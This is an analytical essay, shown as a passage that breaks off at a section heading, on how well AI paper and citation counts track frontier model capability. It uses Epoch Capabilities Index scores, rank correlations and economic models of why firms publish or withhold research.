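# Publication and citation counts as measures of frontier AI capability

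## What the indicators count and what they are meant to track

Bibliometrics measures research using publication records, which show who wrote each paper, where it appeared and which later papers cite it. Universities and funding bodies have long judged researchers this way. Governments, analysts and investors now judge companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) this way too, though they often want to know about the companies' systems rather than their papers. Even a complete list of every company's published AI papers, with the authors' employers and the citations, would not show how well any system works. An official could use the list to identify the company with the most capable AI only if companies with better systems also had different publication records.

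### Five numbers from the same records

Bibliometric indicators are numbers computed from publication records. The paper count is the number of AI papers with at least one author from a given company. The acceptance rate is the share of the company's submissions that selective conferences accept. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, whereas researchers in other fields rely more on journals. Total citations is the number of times later papers cite the company's papers. Citations per paper and citations per author divide that total by the number of papers or authors.

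These can disagree badly. Take two invented laboratories. Alder has 1,000 publishing researchers and Birch has 100.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper count | 400 | 20 | Alder |
| Acceptance rate | 30% (90 of 300) | 50% (5 of 10) | Birch |
| Total citations | 8,000 | 3,000 | Alder |
| Citations per paper | 20 | 150 | Birch |
| Citations per author | 8 | 30 | Birch |

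Alder, the larger laboratory, leads on totals, while Birch leads on ratios such as citations per author. A single paper can change these ratios substantially. If one famous paper drew 2,500 of Birch's 3,000 citations, excluding it would leave Birch with 5 citations per author, fewer than Alder.

Real companies change places just as sharply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a public tracker of companies' AI activity called PARAT, and CSET's *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications* ranked the same companies in two ways, on data up to 2020. By paper count the leaders were Microsoft, Google, IBM, Facebook and Samsung. By the share of a company's AI papers that appeared at top conferences, the leaders were LinkedIn, Spotify, Verizon, Twitter and SenseTime, and Microsoft dropped to 13th. LinkedIn came first with 92% of its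 AI papers at top conferences, though the numbers behind that share were small. In 2020 it had eight papers at those conferences, and Google had 656. (This share is not an acceptance rate. Outsiders seldom know how many papers a company submitted and had rejected, so analysts tend to work with accepted papers alone.)

Each indicator also depends on choices about what to include, which the final figure doesn't show. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, from the CSET project that maintained the tracker, calls a paper "highly cited" if it is in the top tenth of AI papers from its year, and defines "top conferences" by a list of thirteen. The list leaves out ICLR, which had the second-largest attendance in 2025 among the conferences that Stanford University's AI Index follows. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies on papers from 2010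 to mid-2023. They counted only the citations that a paper received in its publication year and the next three years, so that older papers would not have an advantage. They also dropped two companies that had reached their top 25 because of a single outlier, a real example of the Birch problem.

### Who relies on the counts, and why

PARAT was a tool for comparing companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *PARAT* page describes a table of hundreds of firms, from start-ups to the whole S&P 500, which users could sort by papers, patents and hiring. CSET describes an article in *Nature* that used the tracker to rank Alphabet and Microsoft ahead in highly cited AI research. The Observatory closed the tool in May 2026, but the archived dataset, last updated in October 2025, is still available for download.

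The other prominent user of these counts is Stanford HAI, whose annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI papers by country, sector and topic, and lists the organizations behind each year's 100 most-cited papers. Its stated reason for counting papers is that the same method gives a comparable signal every year.

There are also practical reasons to use publication counts. OpenAlex, the catalogue behind both the AI Index and the comparison by Cottier and colleagues, is free and open. Anyone can count a company's papers without its permission, and much the same rule applies to firms in Shenzhen and San Francisco, although the AI Index counts only English-language papers. The records go back decades, while the standard data for the main capability index discussed below begin with models from 2023.

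The people who compile the counts claim less for them than some readers do. CSET's *Counting AI Research* treats the number of papers in an area as a sign of interest or focus, and citations as an attempt to capture quality. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls its data "imperfect proxies" for research, invention and hiring. It warns against using its tracker on its own to rank companies' AI capabilities, though it says a company's numbers may be "illustrative" of its capabilities.

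In the AI Index's figures, industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while, as Stanford HAI notes, its share of notable new models kept growing. The six are probably papers by industry alone, since Google alone had a part in seven that year. Some of the fall may be because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. But a reader who used highly cited papers to judge who builds the strongest systems would have wrongly concluded that companies were losing ground.

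### What "most capable" means

Testing an indicator requires a separate measure of what it is supposed to track. Frontier capability here means how well an organization's best AI system performs across hard tasks, compared with the best systems anywhere at that date. A frontier lab is an organization whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability. Both definitions depend on the best systems at a given date, so a company can stop being a frontier lab without its systems getting worse.

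Measurement normally starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score between 0 and 100%. A single benchmark is a poor ruler. The best models soon score near 100%, after which it cannot tell them apart, and any two models may have taken different tests. The research organization Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

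$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score levels off towards 100% when capability is far above the difficulty and towards 0% when it is far below.

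The slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$, or about $2.77/\alpha_b$, points of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have equal difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The same rise in score therefore takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models of similar strength, but over a narrower range of capability than WeirdML.

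Epoch observes only the scores, and not all of them, so it has to estimate capability, difficulty and slope together from incomplete data. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The estimate is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If several models were scored on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Linking benchmarks this way puts an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark.

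The zero and unit of the capability scale have to be chosen. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Dividing both by some number and multiplying every slope by that number also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score has meaning only relative to those two models. A score of 160 places a model above GPT-5 by half the distance between them. In November 2026 the highest score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

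Is this a fair yardstick for judging paper counts? Mostly, I would argue the case rests on independence, which matters more here than precision.

 

The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores, with no publication data and no assumptions about a model's maker, date or computing power. A match between paper counts and the ECI would therefore not be an artefact of the fit, although the two are not fully independent because some of the scores come from developers' own reports. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with the "time horizon" of the same models, meaning how long the tasks that a model can complete take a human. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, and found an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The median $R^2$ for single benchmarks was 0.62.

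Google DeepMind, one of the companies on the scale, paid for that paper and employed two of its five authors, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own independent product. A more basic worry is that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later topped the general index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, and the index covers only models that somebody has tested. For the same reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, defines the frontier as the highest-ECI model publicly or commercially available on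 a given date, which excludes any stronger model that a company keeps to itself.

### Valid for what?

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what someone uses it to measure, so it depends on the use as much as on the number. An official might use publication records for three very different purposes: to identify the serious AI developers among all companies, to rank the leaders, or to get warning that the lead is about to change.

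Picking out serious developers is the easiest task for these counts. Serious developers differ widely from the rest, a few mistakes do little harm, and two-year-old data are often good enough. Cottier and colleagues chose their 25 companies partly by who had written the 100,000 most-cited works in AI and machine learning. This method can miss new companies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new for their publication measures, although Cottier and colleagues estimated that its Claude 2 model came from the third-largest training run on record.

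An indicator that can separate leading AI developers from other firms can't necessarily rank those developers, which is much harder. Across several hundred firms, paper counts could correlate strongly with capability simply because technology companies have plenty of both and supermarket chains have neither. That correlation would not help rank Google against OpenAI. The leaders are also close in capability. In late 2025 the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, and the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so they were separated by roughly four months of progress.

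The ECI itself is uncertain at a gap that small. Epoch now estimates it with a Bayesian model, which allows direct comparisons between models (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. A fair test of a paper count should check whether it ranks companies correctly when their ECI scores clearly differ, and should not penalize it for swapping two companies that the ECI can barely separate.

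Of the three uses, only warning requires an indicator to be timely. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. On the central estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days, from 18 November 2025 until OpenAI took first place on 11 December.

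Publication data are slow to show change. The paper and citation figures in the 2026 AI Index stop at 2024. Cottier and colleagues needed up to four calendar years of citations for each paper. The Observatory's headline figures are ten-year totals, so a single good or bad year hardly changes them, and they favour companies that have existed for ten years. Such indicators could show a change of leader after it happened, but to warn of one they would need a faster component, such as a measure of sudden drops in what a company publishes.

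### From research to a number

Several steps separate a laboratory's research from its figure in a ranking, and each can weaken the connection between them. The laboratory first decides whether to publish its results. If it submits them to a conference, reviewers accept or reject them. A database then has to credit the paper to the right organization, usually based on the employers its authors list. Finally, other researchers decide whether to cite the paper.

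For papers at conferences, a rough way to write this is

$$N = R \times s \times a \times k$$

where $R$ is the number of significant research results, $s$ is the publication share (the fraction of them that the laboratory publishes), $a$ is the fraction of those published results that appear at the conferences in question, and $k$ is the fraction of those papers that the database credits correctly. Total citations are then $N$ times the average number of citations per paper. A count that includes preprints, which authors post online without review, skips the acceptance step, so $a$ drops out. Joint papers complicate $k$: the Emerging Technology Observatory gives every company on a paper full credit for it, so one paper by Microsoft and Pfizer adds one to each company's total.

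The count ranks two laboratories correctly by research output only if differences in the other factors do not outweigh the difference in $R$. Suppose Birch produced 600 significant results and published 20, while Alder produced 500 and published 400. Birch did more research, but Alder's publication share is 24 times as high, so Alder has 20 times as many papers. A reader could not see this from the table of indicators, because every number in it is based on published papers.

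Even a perfect count of research would not fully measure capability, because a strong model also requires computing power, data and engineering, and a company can build on results that others have published. For this reason, Cottier and colleagues report the size of companies' training runs alongside their papers and citations.

If publication shares vary between companies for reasons unrelated to capability, they add noise, and the ranking by papers only roughly matches the ranking by research. But if the companies with the strongest systems publish the smallest share of their research, because they have the most to lose when rivals read it, then $s$ falls as capability rises. If $s$ falls faster than $R$ grows, the paper count ranks the leading companies in reverse order.

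## Publication rankings compared with capability rankings

Comparing a publication ranking with a capability ranking directly tests whether the leading companies that publish more papers tend to have less capable models. The result depends a good deal on the month and on which companies are included.

### The count in 2023

Cottier and colleagues chose the companies for their 2023 comparison by adding two standard scores, one for citations and one for the number of notable AI systems each company had built, and keeping the top 25. A standard score is a company's distance from the average, in standard deviations. OpenAI would have been too small to make the list if they had used citations alone, and SenseTime, a Chinese company that publicises few of its systems, would have missed it if they had counted only notable systems. The final dataset had 66,175 papers from 23 companies, published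 between January 2010 and June 2023.

Google and Microsoft led on total papers and total citations. Some of the other companies looked very different on citations per paper:

| Company | Papers | Mean citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Alibaba | 3,424 | not given |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
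| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Google and DeepMind have separate rows because DeepMind ran largely independently until 2023, when it merged with another Google laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

OpenAI had the fewest papers of all 23 companies, even after Cottier and colleagues corrected its record by hand. Microsoft had published 89 times as many. Yet OpenAI had the largest known training run. GPT-4 used an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about three times the estimate for Google's PaLM 2. A big training run doesn't guarantee a capable model, but GPT-4 also ranked first on the ECI when the paper data ended. So in mid-2023 the company with the fewest papers had the most capable model, and out-of-date publication data can't explain the mismatch.

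Meta had 20 times as many papers as OpenAI, but its training runs were always smaller than the largest at the time. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the gap was smallest in May 2022, when it was sixfold.

Size and age probably explain much of OpenAI's last place in the paper count. OpenAI dates from 2015 and averaged 31 publishing authors a year, while Baidu averaged more than 200 a year from 2017 onwards. The number of papers a company publishes depends largely on how many people it has writing them. OpenAI's rank is therefore weak evidence that it was holding research back, though it is good evidence that the count was a poor guide to who had the best model.

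### Later counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives a more recent ranking. In December 2024, ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, the public page of PARAT, listed 691 companies, with these at the top by AI papers:

| Rank | Company | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alphabet | 11,213 |
| 2 | Microsoft | 10,706 |
| 3 | IBM | 7,978 |
| 4 | Tencent | 4,915 |
| 5 | Huawei | 4,892 |
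| 6 | Alibaba | 4,316 |
| 7 | Amazon | 4,026 |
| 8 | Samsung | 3,534 |
| 9 | Intel | 3,038 |
| 10 | Meta | 3,032 |

Alphabet and Microsoft have swapped places compared with the 2023 data, which is no surprise given the different periods and databases. Google, Alibaba and Meta are in the same order as before. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. The same goes for xAI and for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, although each of the four had a model that scored above 148 on the ECI by mid-2026. (GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, defines 150.)

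Big technology companies dominate a list like this, so ranking start-ups separately might be fairer to the newer laboratories. Ioannidis and colleagues did this in a 2026 preprint on 317 AI start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion. More than half of them had never led a paper, so a ranking by papers led leaves at least 159 companies tied at zero, regardless of what they have built.

Citations in the same sample of 317 companies were very concentrated, with OpenAI alone receiving nearly 40% of them. Next came Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company; Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models; the driverless-car companies Waymo and Momenta; and Preferred Networks. Anthropic, the other frontier lab in the sample, was seventh, although none of the five companies between it and OpenAI is known for a leading general-purpose model. An investor who used the list to find the best AI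 start-up in 2023 would have done well, but by late 2026 the same method would have missed the company with the highest ECI score.

### Capability standings in 2026

For the capability side, the mid-2026 scores from Epoch AI give the best model of each of five companies:

| Company | Best model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
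| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1 to 162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8 to 160.4 |

The scores fall into two groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are 0.3 points apart, and after a gap of about six points, the other three are within two points of each other. All five intervals overlap, even OpenAI's with Alibaba's. But the models share many benchmarks, and therefore some of the error, so the overlap doesn't mean that every order is equally likely. The order within each group could still easily be wrong.

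All five companies were close to the frontier, with about eight points between first and fifth. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or about four months, since January 2026.

The scores rose quickly over the following months. *The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, tied with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two newer models at the top of the index. Fable 5.2 holds the record score of 174.

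Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which uses a different index, ranked Google's newest model third on 18 November, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two indices differ only in the order of the top two models.

### A rank correlation, step by step

Spearman's rank correlation turns the comparison into one number. It ignores how large the gaps are and uses only the order. The steps are to rank the companies on each measure, take the difference $d$ between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. The coefficient for $n$ companies is then

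$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With identical rankings every $d$ is zero, so $\rho = 1$. A complete reversal gives $-1$.

The table below uses the 2023 paper counts and the mid-2026 ECI scores. Anthropic was too new for the 2023 count, so it appears last.

| Company | Papers | Rank by papers | Rank by ECI | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10,094 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 3,424 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
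| Meta | 3,329 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | not counted | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 32, and so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{5 \times 24} = 1 - 1.6 = -0.6$$

Companies with more papers tended to have less capable models. Adding DeepMind's 755 papers to Google's total does not change the ranking, because Google is already first. Ranking by total citations instead changes little, with Meta moving ahead of Alibaba and the coefficient becoming −0.5.

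Five companies are too few to prove much, though. If papers had nothing to do with capability, all 120 possible orders of the five companies would be equally likely, and 21 of them would give a correlation of −0.6 or lower. Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this negative 17.5% of the time.

Another weakness is the three-year gap between the two measures. Using the tracker's December 2024 counts reduces the gap to about 18 months. Google, Alibaba and Meta keep their order in those counts. Meta is tenth, and OpenAI and Anthropic must both have fewer papers than Meta. The coefficient is −0.6 or −0.7, depending on whether OpenAI or Anthropic has more papers.

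### The same calculation at other dates

The latest available capability scores, from November 2026, put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. With Google third and Meta and Alibaba in their mid-2026 order, the squared rank differences add up to 34 and the coefficient is −0.7. Newer scores for Meta and Alibaba could not change the conclusion much, because as long as OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top two places, the coefficient cannot exceed −0.5 in any ordering of the other three.

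Using an earlier date changes the result far more. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at 154.0, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with Alibaba and Meta behind them. At that point Google was first in both papers and capability, and the coefficient is slightly positive.

| Capability ranking used | Order of the companies | $\rho$ with 2023 papers |
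|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, earlier estimates | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, then Alibaba and Meta in either order | +0.1 or +0.2 |
| End of 2025, later estimates | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, then Alibaba and Meta in either order | −0.2 or −0.1 |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba | −0.6 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, then Meta and Alibaba as in mid-2026 | −0.7 |

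The second row covers the same moment as the first but uses Epoch AI's later re-estimated scores, which moved the GPT-5.2 family, now led by its Pro version at 154.7, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4. Small revisions are routine. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 when GPT-6 Astra entered the index, and by late October Fable 5.1's score was 166. When the leaders are this close, a two-point revision is enough to change the sign of the coefficient.

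The paper ranking is the same in every row, so the correlation changes only because the capability ranking does. An analyst could have reported no relationship in December 2025 and a fairly strong negative one six months later. The negative coefficient describes 2026, but it is not good evidence of a lasting pattern across AI companies.

### Citations per paper did better

Mean citations per paper, which ignores volume, is the bibliometric indicator that best matches the capability rankings. In the 2023 data, OpenAI was first with 125, DeepMind second with 91 and Meta third with 56. Three years later, the best models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta ranked in the same order on the ECI. OpenAI had the fewest papers and so ranked last by volume. In 2023, citations per paper would therefore have given an official a much better idea of the later ranking than the totals.

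It is a small success, however. Three companies can only finish in six orders, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching. The match also depends on treating DeepMind as separate from the rest of Google, which the ECI does not do for recent models. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{755 \times 91 + 10{,}094 \times 43}{755 + 10{,}094} \approx 46$$

citations per paper, which is below Meta's 56. The order becomes OpenAI, Meta, Google, and the last two are wrong. There is some reason to prefer DeepMind's own figure, since the merged laboratory took its name and builds the Gemini models. But Google Brain, the other half of the merger, is in the larger group with the average of 43, and somebody working in 2023 would have had to decide which half mattered.

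The citation ranking also stops matching the capability ranking when citations are divided by the number of authors instead of papers. OpenAI still came first, with 96 citations per author per year, but Meta ranked ahead of DeepMind.

The gap between SenseTime's citation record and its capability ranking is harder to explain. Cottier and colleagues compared the full spread of citations for each company's papers, testing whether one company's papers tend to have more citations than the other's. They found no statistically significant difference between SenseTime and DeepMind ($p = 0.08$). SenseTime had 37 citations per author, compared with 47 for DeepMind and 26 for Microsoft. DeepMind's successor later led the ECI for a time, but SenseTime never has. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States.

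Citations per paper may give some indication of which laboratories do unusually good research, since this measure favored OpenAI when paper counts favored other companies. There is little evidence that it can rank the companies below first place.

### Finding developers and ranking leaders

Paper counts still carry some information about capability. The top ten of the tracker's 691 companies includes three serious AI developers, Google, Meta and Alibaba, along with several companies that are further from the frontier. The list clearly identifies serious developers better than chance would, although the tracker isn't a random sample of companies and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that it may not represent AI activity worldwide.

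Publication rankings match capability rankings less closely when the comparison is limited to the leaders. A correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar on one of the measures, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height helps in basketball, but it predicts much less about who plays best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let $r$ be the correlation across all companies, and let $u$ be the spread of capability among the leaders divided by the spread among all companies. If paper counts scatter equally around the trend at every level of capability, the correlation among the leaders is

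$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose that papers and capability correlate at 0.8 across all companies, which would be very strong, and that the leaders are spread a fifth as widely as the rest. Then

$$r' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1 - 0.64 + 0.64 \times 0.04}} \approx 0.26$$

If paper counts and capability both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.8 means that the company with more papers is the more capable one in about 80% of random pairs. When the correlation for the same indicator is 0.26, that share falls to about 58%, hardly better than chance.

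The spread of a fifth is invented, but the leaders are close together. The five companies in the worked example were within eight points of each other. By comparison, the frontier rose by roughly 35 points in a little over three years, from GPT-4's score of about 126 in March 2023.

Range restriction can weaken a positive correlation but can't by itself make it negative, so something else must explain the −0.6. One possible explanation is that the leading companies withhold more of their research. Another is the choice of companies. The worked example includes Anthropic but leaves out Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI, although all five were missing from the 2023 count. In mid-2026, the four omitted companies' best listed models scored 152.7, 151.4, 149.7 and 148.9, all a little below Alibaba's.

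Adding these four companies and treating them the same way as Anthropic produces a five-way tie for last place by papers. Each of the five gets the average of ranks 5 to 9, which is 7. With ties, Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is about +0.5 here. The coefficient changes from negative to positive because the four added companies have few counted papers and somewhat weaker models, and the smaller group left out companies of this kind.

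Comparisons of well-known companies are generally prone to selection bias. A company usually gets onto an analyst's list because it publishes a lot or because it has a very good model. Companies with neither are left out, so among the rest, a low score on one measure tends to go with a high score on the other. The selection rule used by Cottier and colleagues has this effect, because a company with few citations needed many notable systems to reach the top 25. They had good reasons for the rule, and it kept OpenAI in the data, but it could produce a negative correlation even if no company withheld anything from publication.

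The nine-company figure is also crude because it treats missing companies as having no papers. This is a particular problem for Z.ai, which has close ties to Tsinghua University. Adding Microsoft and IBM, which have thousands of papers, would lower the coefficient again if their best models ranked below the others. There may be no correct list, and the coefficient mostly reflects which companies are included, since adding four moves it from −0.6 to +0.5.

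Under all these changes to the 2026 comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most capable models, remained far from the top by number of papers in both the 2023 data and the later tracker. The count could still be adequate for a user who wanted only a shortlist of large AI developers, but it did not show which company was in front.

### The United States and China

Countries' publication and capability rankings also differ. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (2021) found that China already published more AI papers than any other country but trailed the United States and the United Kingdom in citations. China has since taken the lead in citations too. Both measures therefore rank China first, but according to Epoch AI, its best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.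 National totals are an even less direct guide to capability than company totals because they include many university papers, while companies build the frontier models. Cottier and colleagues also point out that much Chinese industrial research appears outside the venues OpenAlex covers, so a fuller count could widen China's lead in papers while the gap in models stayed the same. Paper counts were still useful for identifying China as a serious competitor, which it is even with a seven-month lag.

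## How the decision to publish or withhold changes the count

Withholding research may be one reason why the companies with the most capable models in 2026 ranked so low in paper counts. How much it distorts the ranking depends on why companies withhold research, and especially on whether their reasons for secrecy get stronger as their systems improve.

### Why companies publish

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of corporate publishing to find out why firms give away research they paid for. About a third of the studies mentioned access to outside knowledge, about a third mentioned recruiting and keeping researchers, and about a quarter mentioned reputation. Some studies mentioned more than one of these reasons.

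Economists have roughly estimated how much the right to publish is worth in recruiting. Researchers want a public record of their work, partly because their next employer can read it. Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who were finishing a job search and found that the more science-oriented employers paid less. Sauermann and Roach found that firms are likely to pay extra when they restrict publishing, and that the extra was larger for researchers who had trained at highly ranked institutions or considered themselves especially gifted. A secretive laboratory may therefore pay the largest premium for the people it most wants to hire. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, AI companies used the right to publish to attract researchers for about a decade, before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT made them more secretive.

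Publishing can also get outsiders to do some of a company's research. If the company describes a method and its unsolved problems, university groups may study them at their own expense, and the company can use what they find. Rotolo and colleagues also list spreading technical standards as a motive. When other researchers adopt a company's software or methods, new employees arrive already knowing how to use them.

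A company may also publish an idea to stop a rival from patenting it, since nobody can patent an idea that is already public. In theoretical work on patent races, the company that is behind is more likely to do this as its chances of overtaking the leader shrink, which would give weaker companies a reason to publish more. But the leader may also publish, to make the patent less valuable and persuade the laggard to give up. Publishing to influence patents has had less empirical testing than the other motives in the review.

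### Why they withhold

The obvious drawback of publishing is that rivals can read the papers. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is the standard example. Its scientists invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Xerox did earn back its investment for a time through inventions closer to its own business, such as the laser printer.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) modelled this trade-off in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*. A company's research makes its own inventions cheaper, but some of the knowledge leaks and makes its rival's inventions cheaper too. The company does research until the saving on its own inventions equals the cost of the research plus the profit it loses to the better-informed rival. More leakage therefore makes research less valuable to the company, and in the simplest version of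 the model, the company does less of it.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined about 800,000 papers by listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. To find out who was using a company's research, they checked whose patents cited its papers. Companies published more when their own patents were likely to use the science and less when rivals' patents were likely to. The researchers don't claim that this association is causal. Their sample includes manufacturers and ends before the race to build large language models.

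The result is also hard to apply to AI companies because the study uses papers to measure research, so a company that did the same research but hid more of it would appear to have done less. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that scientists at American companies published less over the period from 1980 to 2006. The papers alone could not show whether the companies were doing less research or had become more reluctant to publish it. They concluded that research had probably fallen, partly because government statistics showed its share of corporate research and development spending dropping from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009, but they did not rule out a change in publishing habits.

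Patents make publishing less risky in some industries, because a company can publish a discovery and still stop others from selling it. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* notes that patents protect research less well than finished products, and methods for training AI models are particularly hard to protect. A rival would use such a method inside its own data centre, where the patent holder could not easily detect it. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, which excludes many purely mathematical procedures. A patent must also describe the invention publicly, so applying for one reveals much of what secrecy would have protected.

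Companies also withhold research that someone could use to do harm, such as a method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack. A laboratory with a weak model has few such results, so this motive, like the fear of copying, should grow as a company's systems improve.

Unflattering results are different, because a company at any level of capability can have them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe how technology companies require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing. They note that Facebook has published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but they know of no published study from Facebook about an intervention that failed. Hiding unflattering results lowers a company's paper count, but there is little reason to expect the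 best companies to hide the most, since a company whose model did badly in its own tests has, if anything, more to hide.

### When silence is a bad sign

An investor might still argue that a company with strong research would want people to know about it, so a short list of papers is a sign of weakness. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 when this reasoning works. Suppose investors know only that a company's technology is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that any company can prove its true value for free. If all companies stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 50, for each. Every company worth more than 50 would then gain by proving it. Investors would realise that the companies still silent were worth between 0 and 50 and would pay only 25, so those worth more than 25 would disclose as well. This continues until only the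 worst companies have any reason to stay silent.

Verrecchia changed one assumption in 1983. As Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of slides on the model, disclosure in Verrecchia's version has a cost, and managers withhold everything below some threshold of quality. Continuing the example, suppose that disclosure costs a company 20 because it helps rivals. If companies worth less than $t$ stay silent, investors value each of them at the average, $t/2$. A company exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

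$$t - 20 = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 40$$

Now a company worth 35 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 15 instead of 20. Investors can't distinguish it from a company worth nothing.

With a fixed cost, however, the very best companies still disclose. A company worth 95 would much rather pay 20 than have investors value it at 20. For the strongest companies to stay silent, the cost has to be higher for them than for others, which is plausible if the best research is also the most useful to copy. Here is an invented case with three companies, in which investors know the possible values but not which company is which:

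| Company | True value | Cost of disclosing | Worth after disclosing | Worth if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Middling | 60 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| Strong | 90 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Only the middling company discloses. Investors value each of the other two at 50, the average of 10 and 90, which is too high for the company worth 10 and too low for the one worth 90. An observer who ranked the three by what they published would put the middling company first.

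This outcome depends partly on what investors already believe. If they assumed that only weak companies stay silent, they would value silence at 10, and the strong company would disclose because 40 is better than 10. A company can keep secrets without seeming weak when people have another reason to think well of it. AI companies can often provide one, since customers can test a model without learning how the company trained it. A new laboratory with no product therefore has a stronger reason to publish than one with a leading product, which has less need for papers as advertising.

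### How far the publication share has to fall

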